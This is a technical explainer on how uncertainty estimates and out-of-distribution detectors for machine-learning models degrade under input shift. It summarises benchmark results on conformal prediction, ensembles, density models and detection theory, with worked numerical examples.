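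An ensemble may not reveal this uncertainty. Young trained networks on a slightly noisy version of the problem, over many repetitions with different hidden bits. The best possible answer about place 1 was 50%, and every network learned it. The correct epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 on the scale used, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training. Because the networks all gave the same answer, the missing knowledge looked like noise in the data. A calibration test would not detect the problem either, because the 50% answer is perfectly calibrated across the repetitions.

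If a small share of the training data comes from place 1, the uncertainty starts to fall, but the number of training examples needed is inversely proportional to that share. When one recording in 10,000 comes from place 1, a set of 1,000 recordings has about a 90% chance of containing none. Collecting a few labelled examples in place 1 is far more efficient than enlarging the old dataset.

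## How much reliability is lost as inputs shift

Theory explains why uncertainty estimates fail away from the training data, but not how much reliability they lose. To measure the loss, researchers fit an estimator under one set of conditions and test it under others, ideally with shifts that increase in steps from mild to severe.

### Early tests on classifiers

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on shifted inputs. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also tested a classifier of newsgroup posts on topics outside its training set, and randomly replaced categories in a dataset of advert clicks. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell as the shift grew, for every method tested.

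Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues fitted the constant for temperature scaling on undistorted photographs. The method worked well on other undistorted photographs and on slightly distorted ones, but its calibration error rose significantly under strong distortion. On the advert data, temperature scaling moved the predicted probabilities further from the true outcomes.

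Deep ensembles did best on most measures. Each ensemble had ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit. Their extra capacity does not explain the advantage, because doubling the number of filters in a single network improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium to strong distortion. On handwritten digits, however, variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for every weight in the network, did best. On the advert data, Monte Carlo dropout gave better probabilities than ensembles when the chance of replacing a category exceeded 60%. Ensembles also lost calibration under shift, but less than the other methods did. Most of the shifts were artificial, so a real change of season or place may cause a larger or smaller loss.

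### Three levels of shift in engineering data

In October 2026, Lawal and colleagues published a comparison that uses numerical outputs and physically meaningful shifts. In one of its datasets, a model predicts the electrical output of a power plant, and the shift variable is the outdoor temperature. The comparison has three levels:

- *In distribution:* the model trains on a random 70% of the plant's cooler hours and faces the other 30% as a test.
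- *Soft shift:* training and test hours cover the same range of temperatures, but the test hours are mostly warm. An hour one standard deviation warmer than average has an 18% chance of entering the pool of training data, compared with 82% for an hour one standard deviation cooler.
- *Hard shift:* the model trains on hours from the coolest 75% and faces only the hottest 25%.

The table describes the hard shift in each of the seven datasets. The last column gives the median increase in the models' prediction errors from the in-distribution test to the hard-shift test.

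| Predicted quantity | Training conditions | Test conditions | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days | 3.6 times |
| Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6 times |
| Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours | 1.4 times |
| Water resistance of a yacht | Lower speeds for the hull's length | Higher speeds | 70 times |
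| Wear of a ship's turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times |
| Remaining life of a jet engine | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults | 1.4 times |
| Carbon monoxide in city air | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2 times |

Lawal and colleagues classify the first five hard shifts as extrapolations and the last two as conditional shifts.

They tested 12 methods, each producing 95% intervals, and tuned them only on data from the training conditions, as an engineer would have to do before deployment. Five of the methods are Gaussian processes, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, a Bayesian neural network based on variational inference, and NGBoost, which uses decision trees to learn a mean and a variance. Three are quantile methods, which directly predict the values that 2.5% and 97.5% of possible answers should fall below. The remaining four are conformal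 methods, including conformalised quantile regression (CQR), which starts from a quantile interval and moves both ends by an amount calculated from held-out examples.

The next table gives the average coverage over the seven datasets. Width is a fraction of the full range of the predicted quantity in each dataset, so a width of 0.5 means that the average interval spans half of that range.

| Method | In distribution | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
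|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Quantile boosted trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
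| Quantile neural network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Basic conformal prediction | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| CQR | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted CQR (answered inputs only) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

In distribution, the conformal methods covered at least 0.946 of the true values on every dataset. Under soft shift, coverage fell modestly on average, but more in some subgroups than in others. The deep ensemble covered 0.91 of all test examples but only 0.81 of those in the worst subgroup. For the concrete, yacht and ship data, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, and the worst band was furthest from the training conditions.

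Under hard shift, average coverage ranged from only 0.40 to 0.75 among the 11 methods that give an interval for every input. The two Gaussian process methods had the highest coverage, mainly because their intervals were very wide. With one common kernel, the Gaussian process covered every hard-shift example in the ship data, but its intervals were useless because they were twice as wide as the full range of the predicted quantity. Lawal and colleagues found no method that gave consistently better intervals than the others under hard shift, though a test on seven datasets could easily miss a real difference.

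Small prediction errors did not guarantee reliable intervals. Basic conformal prediction, NGBoost and the quantile random forest had the smallest errors under hard shift, but their intervals covered only 40% to 55% of the true values because the intervals did not widen as the errors grew.

### Extrapolation and conditional shift compared

Across the 11 methods, coverage averaged 0.46 on the five extrapolation datasets and 0.81 on the two conditional shifts. This doesn't show that conditional shift is generally less harmful, because errors on the two conditional datasets grew only 1.4 and 2 times, and coverage tended to fall more where errors grew more (rank correlation 0.74 across all pairs of method and dataset). A conditional shift that changed the answers more, such as a badly knocked stereo camera, could do much more damage.

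In the building data, extrapolation caused some methods' intervals to miss nearly every true value. Heating load rises with the share of glazing, and the models were trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing. At 40%, the average heating load was 25.4 kWh/m². The quantile random forest and CQR both predicted 22.8, the value they had learned for 25%, because decision trees give constant outputs beyond their last threshold. For each of the five tree-based methods that always answer, the intervals contained only 2% to 4% of the true values. Conformal calibration did not help because it adjusted the intervals by an amount learned where the predictions were still accurate. The deep ensemble continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5, while the Gaussian process moved back towards its prior and predicted 21.9 with a wider interval. These predictions come from one training run, but the coverage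 figures are averages over five.

Continuing a trend is not always enough to maintain coverage. Over all seven datasets, the deep ensemble's coverage under hard shift was only 0.60, although its interval widths still tracked its errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.23 for the tree-based quantile methods and about zero for basic conformal prediction, so rescaling could not make their widths informative.

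In the air-quality data, coverage dropped abruptly when the season changed. Lawal and colleagues tested four methods on held-out hours from the months before December, and each method's intervals covered 0.93 to 0.97 of the true values, so an engineer who checked them only in autumn would have had no warning of the drop. From December to March, monthly coverage was 0.69 to 0.74 for the Gaussian process, 0.77 to 0.84 for the deep ensemble and 0.86 to 0.93 for CQR.

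This was the only long field deployment in the comparison. The building, ship and jet-engine data come from simulators, and the yacht data come from towing-tank tests. All the models were small and trained on at most 3,000 examples, and each dataset had only one shift variable and one threshold for the hard shift, so the exact percentages may not apply to large vision networks.

### Tuning on data from the old conditions

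Engineers usually choose a model's settings by comparing candidates on held-out data. Lawal and colleagues scored each candidate by the width of its intervals plus a penalty for every true value outside them. The penalty is 40 times the distance to the nearer end of the interval, so very wide intervals score badly, as do narrow ones that miss the true value by much.

They then checked whether the settings that improved this score on held-out training data also improved it in the final tests. The rank correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 in distribution and 0.40 under soft shift, but 0.04 under hard shift. The tuned model beat the default one in 59% of cases in distribution, 58% under soft shift and 49% under hard shift, so under hard shift choosing between them at random would have worked about as well.

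Tuning produced large gains and losses despite the near-zero correlation. It usually replaced the Gaussian process's default kernel with one that allows rougher functions. For the conformal Gaussian process under hard shift, this raised coverage on the building data from 0.25 to 0.72 but reduced it on the ship data from 1.00 to 0.54. These outcomes could not be told apart using held-out data from the old conditions, because a kernel's score on such data depends little on how it behaves outside their range. More tuning of the same kind would not solve this problem. Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting results for several kernels or network designs when extrapolation is likely.

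### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction is designed to keep the coverage guarantee under covariate shift. It requires inputs from the new conditions, but not their labels.

The first step is to estimate the *density ratio* w(x), which is how many times more common an input x is under the new conditions than under the old ones. To do this, an engineer can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives x a 75% probability of being new, then the estimate of w(x) is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

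The second step is to find a *weighted quantile* of the held-out errors. Basic conformal prediction counts every error equally. The weighted version gives each error the weight w(x) of its input, so errors on inputs that are common under the new conditions count for more. It also adds the new input's weight to the total and treats its unknown error as infinitely large. The engineer then sorts the errors from smallest to largest and adds up their weights until they reach 95% of the total. The error at that point sets the width of the interval.

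The third step applies when the held-out errors together have less than 95% of the total weight. The cumulative weight then doesn't reach 95% at any finite error, so the interval is infinite, which in practice amounts to an abstention.

Suppose there are 100 held-out errors, each with a weight of 1. The table shows how the result depends on the weight of the new input.

| Weight of the new input | Total weight | 95% of the total | Result |
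|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 95.95 | Interval set by the 96th smallest error |
| 4 | 104 | 98.8 | Interval set by the 99th smallest error |
| 6 | 106 | 100.7 | Infinite interval |

The method can also abstain when the old and new inputs overlap. Suppose that 95 of the 100 held-out inputs have a weight of 0.1 and five have a weight of 10. A new input that resembles those five also has a weight of 10. Together, the held-out errors have 59.5 of the total weight of 69.5, or 86%, which is too little for a finite interval. The *effective sample size* is the square of the sum of the held-out weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 7, so the 100 held-out errors count for about as much as seven equally weighted ones.

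Lawal and colleagues applied this weighting to CQR, where the held-out "error" is the distance by which a true value lies outside the original quantile interval. Under soft shift, the method covered 95% of the true values on the inputs it answered. It abstained on at most 1% of inputs in the four datasets with an effective sample size above 120, but on 54% of the building data and 76% of the yacht data, where the effective sample sizes were 12 and 7. It abstained because it had too few relevant held-out examples, and better estimates of the density ratio would not have helped. In six datasets, the researchers had set the shift themselves and could calculate the ratio exactly, but using the exact ratio slightly increased abstention, from 26% of inputs to 28%.

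Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of inputs on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. Abstaining is sensible when nobody has measured an error near the new inputs, but a system that abstains this often needs a fallback for almost every decision, such as a safety margin, a person or a new measurement.

For concrete older than 28 days, the method answered only 3% of inputs, about eight in each run, and its intervals contained 67% of the true values. That figure is imprecise because there were so few answers, but it shows that a finite interval does not prove an input is safe to answer. In theory, the density ratio is infinite where there is no training data. The estimated ratio may still be finite there, and the method then returns an interval that the data don't justify.

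On the two conditional shifts, the method answered 63% of the jet-engine inputs, covering 97% of the true values, and 32% of the air-quality inputs, covering 95%. These results are good, but its guarantee does not extend to conditional shift.

### Image classifiers and vision-language models

Coverage applies to numerical intervals. Classifiers are often judged by whether the warning score still ranks wrong answers above right ones. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger and colleagues tested this by withholding a classifier's least confident answers first, measuring the error rate among the rest, and averaging that rate over all possible cut-offs. Their test images included distorted photographs, wildlife-camera pictures, tissue samples, and objects from classes missing in training.

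The classifier's ordinary softmax confidence performed best overall, beating Monte Carlo dropout, several scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, and a network trained to predict the classifier's confidence in the correct class. The comparison did not include deep ensembles, so it does not contradict the results of Ovadia and colleagues. The measure depends only on the order of the scores and the classifier's accuracy, so softmax confidence may still be poorly calibrated under shift.

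*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained error predictor with an untrained score more directly. Both are used to detect errors by CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text description of each class. The error predictor, ViLU, learned from CLIP's right and wrong answers on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The untrained score, MCM, depends only on how well the image matches the descriptions. The table gives the AUROC for detecting CLIP's errors on ImageNet, on artistic renderings such as cartoons (ImageNet-R), and on distorted photographs (ImageNet-C).

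| Test images | CLIP's accuracy | Trained error predictor (ViLU) | Untrained score (MCM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 0.895 | 0.808 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.3% | 0.782 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet-C | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.721 |

Training gave the error predictor, ViLU, a large advantage on familiar photographs. That advantage nearly disappeared on distorted photographs and disappeared on renderings, even though CLIP was more accurate on renderings than on ordinary photographs. According to Zhou and colleagues, ViLU tended to give renderings high uncertainty whether CLIP was right or wrong. What it had learned about CLIP's errors on photographs did not apply to cartoons.

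However, the loss depends on the data. On distorted versions of the small CIFAR-10 photographs, ViLU's AUROC fell only from 0.979 to 0.950. Zhou and colleagues also propose an error predictor that keeps updating its description of the inputs from unlabelled test images. It reached 0.905 on renderings and 0.863 on distorted photographs. Their results need some caution, because two other methods have identical scores for ImageNet and ImageNet-C, which may be a copying error.

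*VLM-UQBench* (2026) tests nine vision-language models that write free text, using three datasets and changes to the image, the text or both. Hallucinations often accompanied uncertainty in the image or the text, but changes in the uncertainty scores tracked hallucinations only weakly. Some scores that looked like good detectors may have relied on the length of the answer, so a score with a high AUROC would still need to be compared with answer length alone.

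### Computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates a program by looking at the screen and choosing where to click. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best uncertainty method for one agent is also the best for another. For four agents with public weights, each run on four datasets, they ranked 27 methods by how well each detected wrong clicks. They then measured the correlation between rankings, which is 1 when the order is the same.

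The correlation was as high as 0.969 for the same agent on different datasets, and it averaged 0.705 over all pairs of agent and dataset. Only eight of the methods work with commercial models, whose internal calculations are not accessible. One public model's ranking of these eight had an average correlation of 0.08 with the rankings from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 12 comparisons.

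The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. On one dataset of screenshots, this gave an AUROC of 0.966 for Gemini, 0.556 for GPT and 0.524 for Claude. A developer who tested only Gemini would have chosen a method that was barely better than guessing for the other two.

Kumar and colleagues also used conformal prediction to draw a circle around each click that should contain the centre of the correct target 90% of the time. Coverage was mostly close to 90%, though slightly low for Gemini on a difficult dataset, at 88.4%. But on that dataset, the circles for the public models needed a radius of 833 to 1,547 pixels, large enough to include many wrong buttons, compared with 132 to 269 pixels on an easier dataset.

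These experiments test whether the choice of method carries over, but they don't measure how much calibration a given method loses under shift. They also cover only single clicks, and an agent's errors can build up over a long task.

### An error predictor in unseen weather

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, tested an error predictor on a safety-related task in a flight simulator. A neural network used images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the nose wheel was from the centre line of a runway or taxiway. The network trained on images from clear weather at noon. A Gaussian process then learned to predict the network's error from the network's image features, using 600 examples from clear and overcast weather at noon.

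On other images from these two conditions, 68% of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the Gaussian process's prediction, and 91% fell within two. A perfectly calibrated bell curve would give 68% and 95%, so the error predictor was reasonably accurate in the conditions it had learned from.

Asaadi and colleagues then tested it in fog at noon and in clear weather at 6 pm, two conditions it had not encountered. Its uncertainty rose noticeably in both. They conclude that neither the network nor the error predictor can be trusted in these conditions, and suggest using the rise in uncertainty as a warning.

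Uncertainty was sometimes high even when the weather was not new. On one run in clear weather at noon, it was high for about the first 350 images, and some actual errors lay more than two standard deviations from the prediction. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that too few of their 600 examples came from that part of the airport's conditions. They do not report how often the wider error bars contained the actual errors in fog or at 6 pm. The experiment therefore supports using the error predictor to detect unfamiliar conditions, but not to estimate how far the aircraft might be from the centre line in them.

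## Detecting unfamiliar inputs as a separate warning

If an uncertainty estimator is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, engineers can add a separate test that flags those inputs, however confident the model is. Most of these tests are *post-hoc*, meaning they work with an already trained model and need neither retraining nor examples of unfamiliar inputs. Each test scores every input and flags it when the score crosses a threshold.

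Nobody knows the unfamiliar inputs in advance, so the threshold has to be set using familiar ones. Benchmarks usually set it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and the other 5% cause false alarms. The standard measure, *FPR95*, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass at this threshold. Lower is better, and random scores would give 95%.

| Detector | What it stores | What it computes for a new input | When it raises an alarm |
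|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Average features of each class, and a covariance matrix | Scaled distance to the nearest class average | Distance too large |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of every training example | Distance to the k closest examples | Distance too large |
| Energy | Nothing beyond the classifier | A smoothed maximum of the raw class scores | Value too low |
| Density model | A generative model of the training inputs | Probability density of the input | Density too low |
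| Reconstruction | A network that compresses and rebuilds inputs | Difference between the input and its rebuilt copy | Difference too large |

### Distance to the training features

The Mahalanobis detector uses the features e(x) from the network's last layer before the class scores. It stores the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features normally vary. The score is

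M(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ adjusts each distance for the usual spread in that direction. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, an input 5 units from the nearest class average along the first feature scores 25, but one 5 units away along the second scores only 1.

A nearest-neighbour detector does not assume that each class forms a single cluster, but it needs more memory. Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, stored 1,536 numbers for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, about 5 GB in total.

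Both detectors fail if the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, which is the feature collapse described earlier. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs, whose features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

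Even when some features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, many others only add noise to the distance. With ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a given unfamiliar dataset from the familiar data. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar data, and the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others.

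### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The energy score combines the raw class scores z_c into one number:

E(x) = T ln Σ_c exp(z_c / T),

where the temperature T is usually 1. (Some papers reverse the sign.) Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the raw scores, whereas energy also depends on their overall level. For example, raw scores of 10, 2 and 2 give the same softmax confidence as 2, −6 and −6, namely 99.9%. Their energies are 10.0 and 2.0, so a threshold of 5 would flag only the second input.

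The energy detector adds little overhead because it stores nothing new, but it has the same faults as the classifier. In a ReLU network, raw scores can keep growing as an input moves in a straight line away from the training data, and the energy then grows too. Output-based scores are also poor at separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that these scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores also could not distinguish pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 classifiers and several unfamiliar datasets, their average FPR95 was over 60%.

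### Density and reconstruction models

A generative model can learn the probability density p(x) of the training inputs without labels. Flagging inputs with a low density can miss unfamiliar ones, because Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the density can be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

They used Glow, a model that transforms an image x step by step into a point f(x) with a simple, known distribution p_z. The density of the image follows exactly:

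log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The second term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses space around x. Nalisnick and colleagues reported the result in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar test images |
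|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gives a typical house-number image about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image, even though it was trained on CIFAR-10. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, had the same problem. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers.

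Nalisnick and colleagues explain the effect using the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model. A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions shows how this can happen. If every value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the log density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre. Density is therefore highest at the centre, but almost no training examples lie there, and their squared distance is about 3,072. Examples from an unfamiliar dataset with the same mean but half the variance have a squared distance of about 1,536, so their log density is about 768 higher.

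This suggests flagging inputs with unusually high densities as well as those with unusually low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests this idea on small batches of images. The method fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have densities in the same range. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the densities of CIFAR images overlapped so much with those of new faces that no threshold could reliably reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the faces.

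Reconstruction detectors rely on a network rebuilding inputs less accurately when they are unlike its training data. But the network may learn general ways to compress images that work just as well on unfamiliar ones. According to *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), a variational autoencoder trained on images of clothing rebuilt handwritten digits in high quality.

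### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers test these detectors by pairing a familiar dataset with unfamiliar ones, and the OpenOOD benchmark standardises which datasets they use. According to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), the ImageNet version has *near* sets, whose classes resemble the familiar ones, and *far* sets, such as close-ups of textures. A "full-spectrum" version also counts distorted and drawn pictures of familiar classes as familiar, so a detector gets no credit for reacting to a change of style.

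Some tests that use inputs very different from the familiar data are now too easy to be informative. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an FPR95 of 0.00% on handwritten digits, compared with 37% on the similar photographs of CIFAR-100.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on a strong ImageNet classifier. The table gives the best result on some of the unfamiliar datasets.

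| Unfamiliar images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The figures are somewhat optimistic because an engineer could not choose the best detector separately for each unknown dataset. However, some older datasets contain pictures of familiar classes mislabelled as unfamiliar, which a detector should accept.

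Rozumnyi and colleagues built the last dataset from ImageNet's labelling errors. Annotators checked 2,597 doubtful images from the ImageNet validation set and found 655 that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. These images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot rely on differences in style, as it may on other benchmarks. They are also unusually hard to detect, since people had already mistaken them for familiar classes.

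No single detector is best in general. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared one network design but differed in training. The type of unfamiliar data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of classifier and detector explained another 21%. Several leading detectors worked best with the standard training method, probably because their designers had developed them on it. Once accuracy exceeded that of the standard model, more accurate classifiers did not make detection easier. An engineer therefore has to test detectors on the classifier that will be used in deployment.

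### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether more training data would eventually solve the problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call out-of-distribution detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest achievable error as the amount of data grows. The algorithm must do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

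Detection is generally not learnable if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose an input is twice as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one. Raising an alarm is the better decision if half of all inputs are unfamiliar, but not if only 1% are. This share cannot be estimated from any amount of training data, because the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs.

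Even when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable for all such pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Otherwise unfamiliar inputs may lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones, and no boundary based on a finite sample suits every case. Digital images are finite in number, but this helps little in practice, because a detector that memorised the familiar images and flagged all others would first need to see nearly every familiar image.

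Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable with a nearest-neighbour detector if unfamiliar inputs are always at least some minimum distance from familiar ones, the range of inputs is bounded, and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. With enough training data, every familiar input will have a stored neighbour closer than the minimum distance, and no unfamiliar input will. This is consistent with the good results on far datasets. Near datasets may overlap with the familiar data, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible on such datasets.

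*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to AUROC and again concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, but these are worst-case results. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker definition of learnability, which essentially lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Under this definition, several of the negative results become positive.

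### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors fail for a shared reason, which better scoring formulas cannot fix. A detector should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar). A density model estimates only the denominator. Feature distances and output scores estimate neither term, because they measure whether the features are unusual or the classifier is undecided.

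In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs follow a curve of the same shape centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −1 and 1 the same density. But if both kinds of input are equally common, an input at 1 is equally likely to be familiar or unfamiliar, while the odds that an input at −1 is familiar are about 55 to 1.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

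- *Adding an "other" class.* They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.
- *Training for low confidence on collected outliers.* This improved detection on most sets of new classes, but it reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the classifier should still recognise.
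- *Measuring epistemic uncertainty.* With unlimited familiar data, this uncertainty vanishes, as it does in SNGP, though unfamiliar inputs still exist.
- *Using larger models.* Even with a very large pretrained network, a linear classifier trained on both kinds of features could not fully separate them, leaving an error of over 5%. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might do better.

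Engineers can supply some of the missing information about unfamiliar inputs. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this with vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches a written label. Besides the 1,000 familiar class names, they gave the model a list of *negative labels*, the names of other things. Each label gets a weight of exp(similarity / 0.01), and the score is the familiar names' share of the total weight. Suppose a photo of a fish has a similarity of 0.30 to the familiar name "electric ray" and 0.32 to the negative label "Denison barb", and the other labels' weights are negligible. The familiar share is then 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%, compared with 100% without the negative label.

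For their best vision-language model, FPR95 on the hard dataset was 71.8% without negative labels and 68.9% with labels from a general dictionary. It fell to 51.3% when a language model listed close relatives of each familiar class, and to 6.0% with the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. A real detector could not use those names, because nobody has them in advance, but the 6.0% shows that the model's features were good enough to separate the images, unlike the cat classifier's. The results therefore support Li and colleagues' diagnosis that information about the alternatives is missing, but not the view that pretrained features are the main obstacle. The results are less encouraging for robots, because it is hard to list everything a robot might see.

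### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect OOD detector would be poor at detecting failures, as this invented count of 1,000 frames from the small wheeled robot shows.

| | Depth right | Depth wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 930 (dry floor) | 20 (dark edge of a wall) |
| Unfamiliar input | 40 (new carpet) | 10 (first puddle) |

The detector would flag all 50 unfamiliar frames, but only 10 of them are failures, a precision of 20%. It would miss the 20 failures on familiar frames, so its recall would be 33%.

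Krumpl and colleagues measured this difference across their 56 classifiers. The figures in the table are AUROCs. GRAM, one of the detectors, compares an input's feature statistics in many layers of the network with those of the training images.

| Score | Right vs wrong answers on familiar images | Correctly classified familiar images vs unfamiliar images | Misclassified familiar images vs unfamiliar images |
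|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images equally well whether the classifier is right or wrong about the familiar ones, but it doesn't identify which familiar images the classifier gets wrong. Softmax confidence is good at finding wrong answers but often fails to distinguish them from unfamiliar images. An OOD score can even be misleading about failures. In one robot test in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026), a feature-distance score detected failures with an AUROC of 0.369, which is worse than guessing.

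Ramalho and Miranda combined the two kinds of information. Their error predictor is a small network that receives the features of an input's 10 nearest training examples, whether each one's label matches the classifier's answer, and the softmax confidence. The classifier still made enough mistakes on its own training set to train the predictor, and they used no unfamiliar images in training. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers (first two rows) and unfamiliar images (last two).

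| Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Combined error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on ImageNet | 0.844 | 0.786 | 0.862 |
| Wrong answers on distorted images | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.862 |
| Images of new classes | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| House numbers | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.948 |

The combination beat the better single score in every row, but only by 0.01 to 0.02. The last two tests also left out familiar images that the classifier got wrong. This favours scores that respond to mistakes, as the results for softmax confidence in the previous table show.

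### How often an alarm is right

Failures are rare in a system that works well, so most alarms can be false even if the detector is good. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is a failure, and a detector catches 95% of failures and flags 5% of all other frames. In a million frames, the detector catches 950 of the 1,000 failures and also flags 49,950 of the other 999,000 frames. Only about 1.9% of its 50,900 alarms are correct.

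In general, if a share π of frames are failures, the detector catches a share r of them and it flags a share f of the rest, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

In this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right. The problem does not show up in AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on how common failures are.

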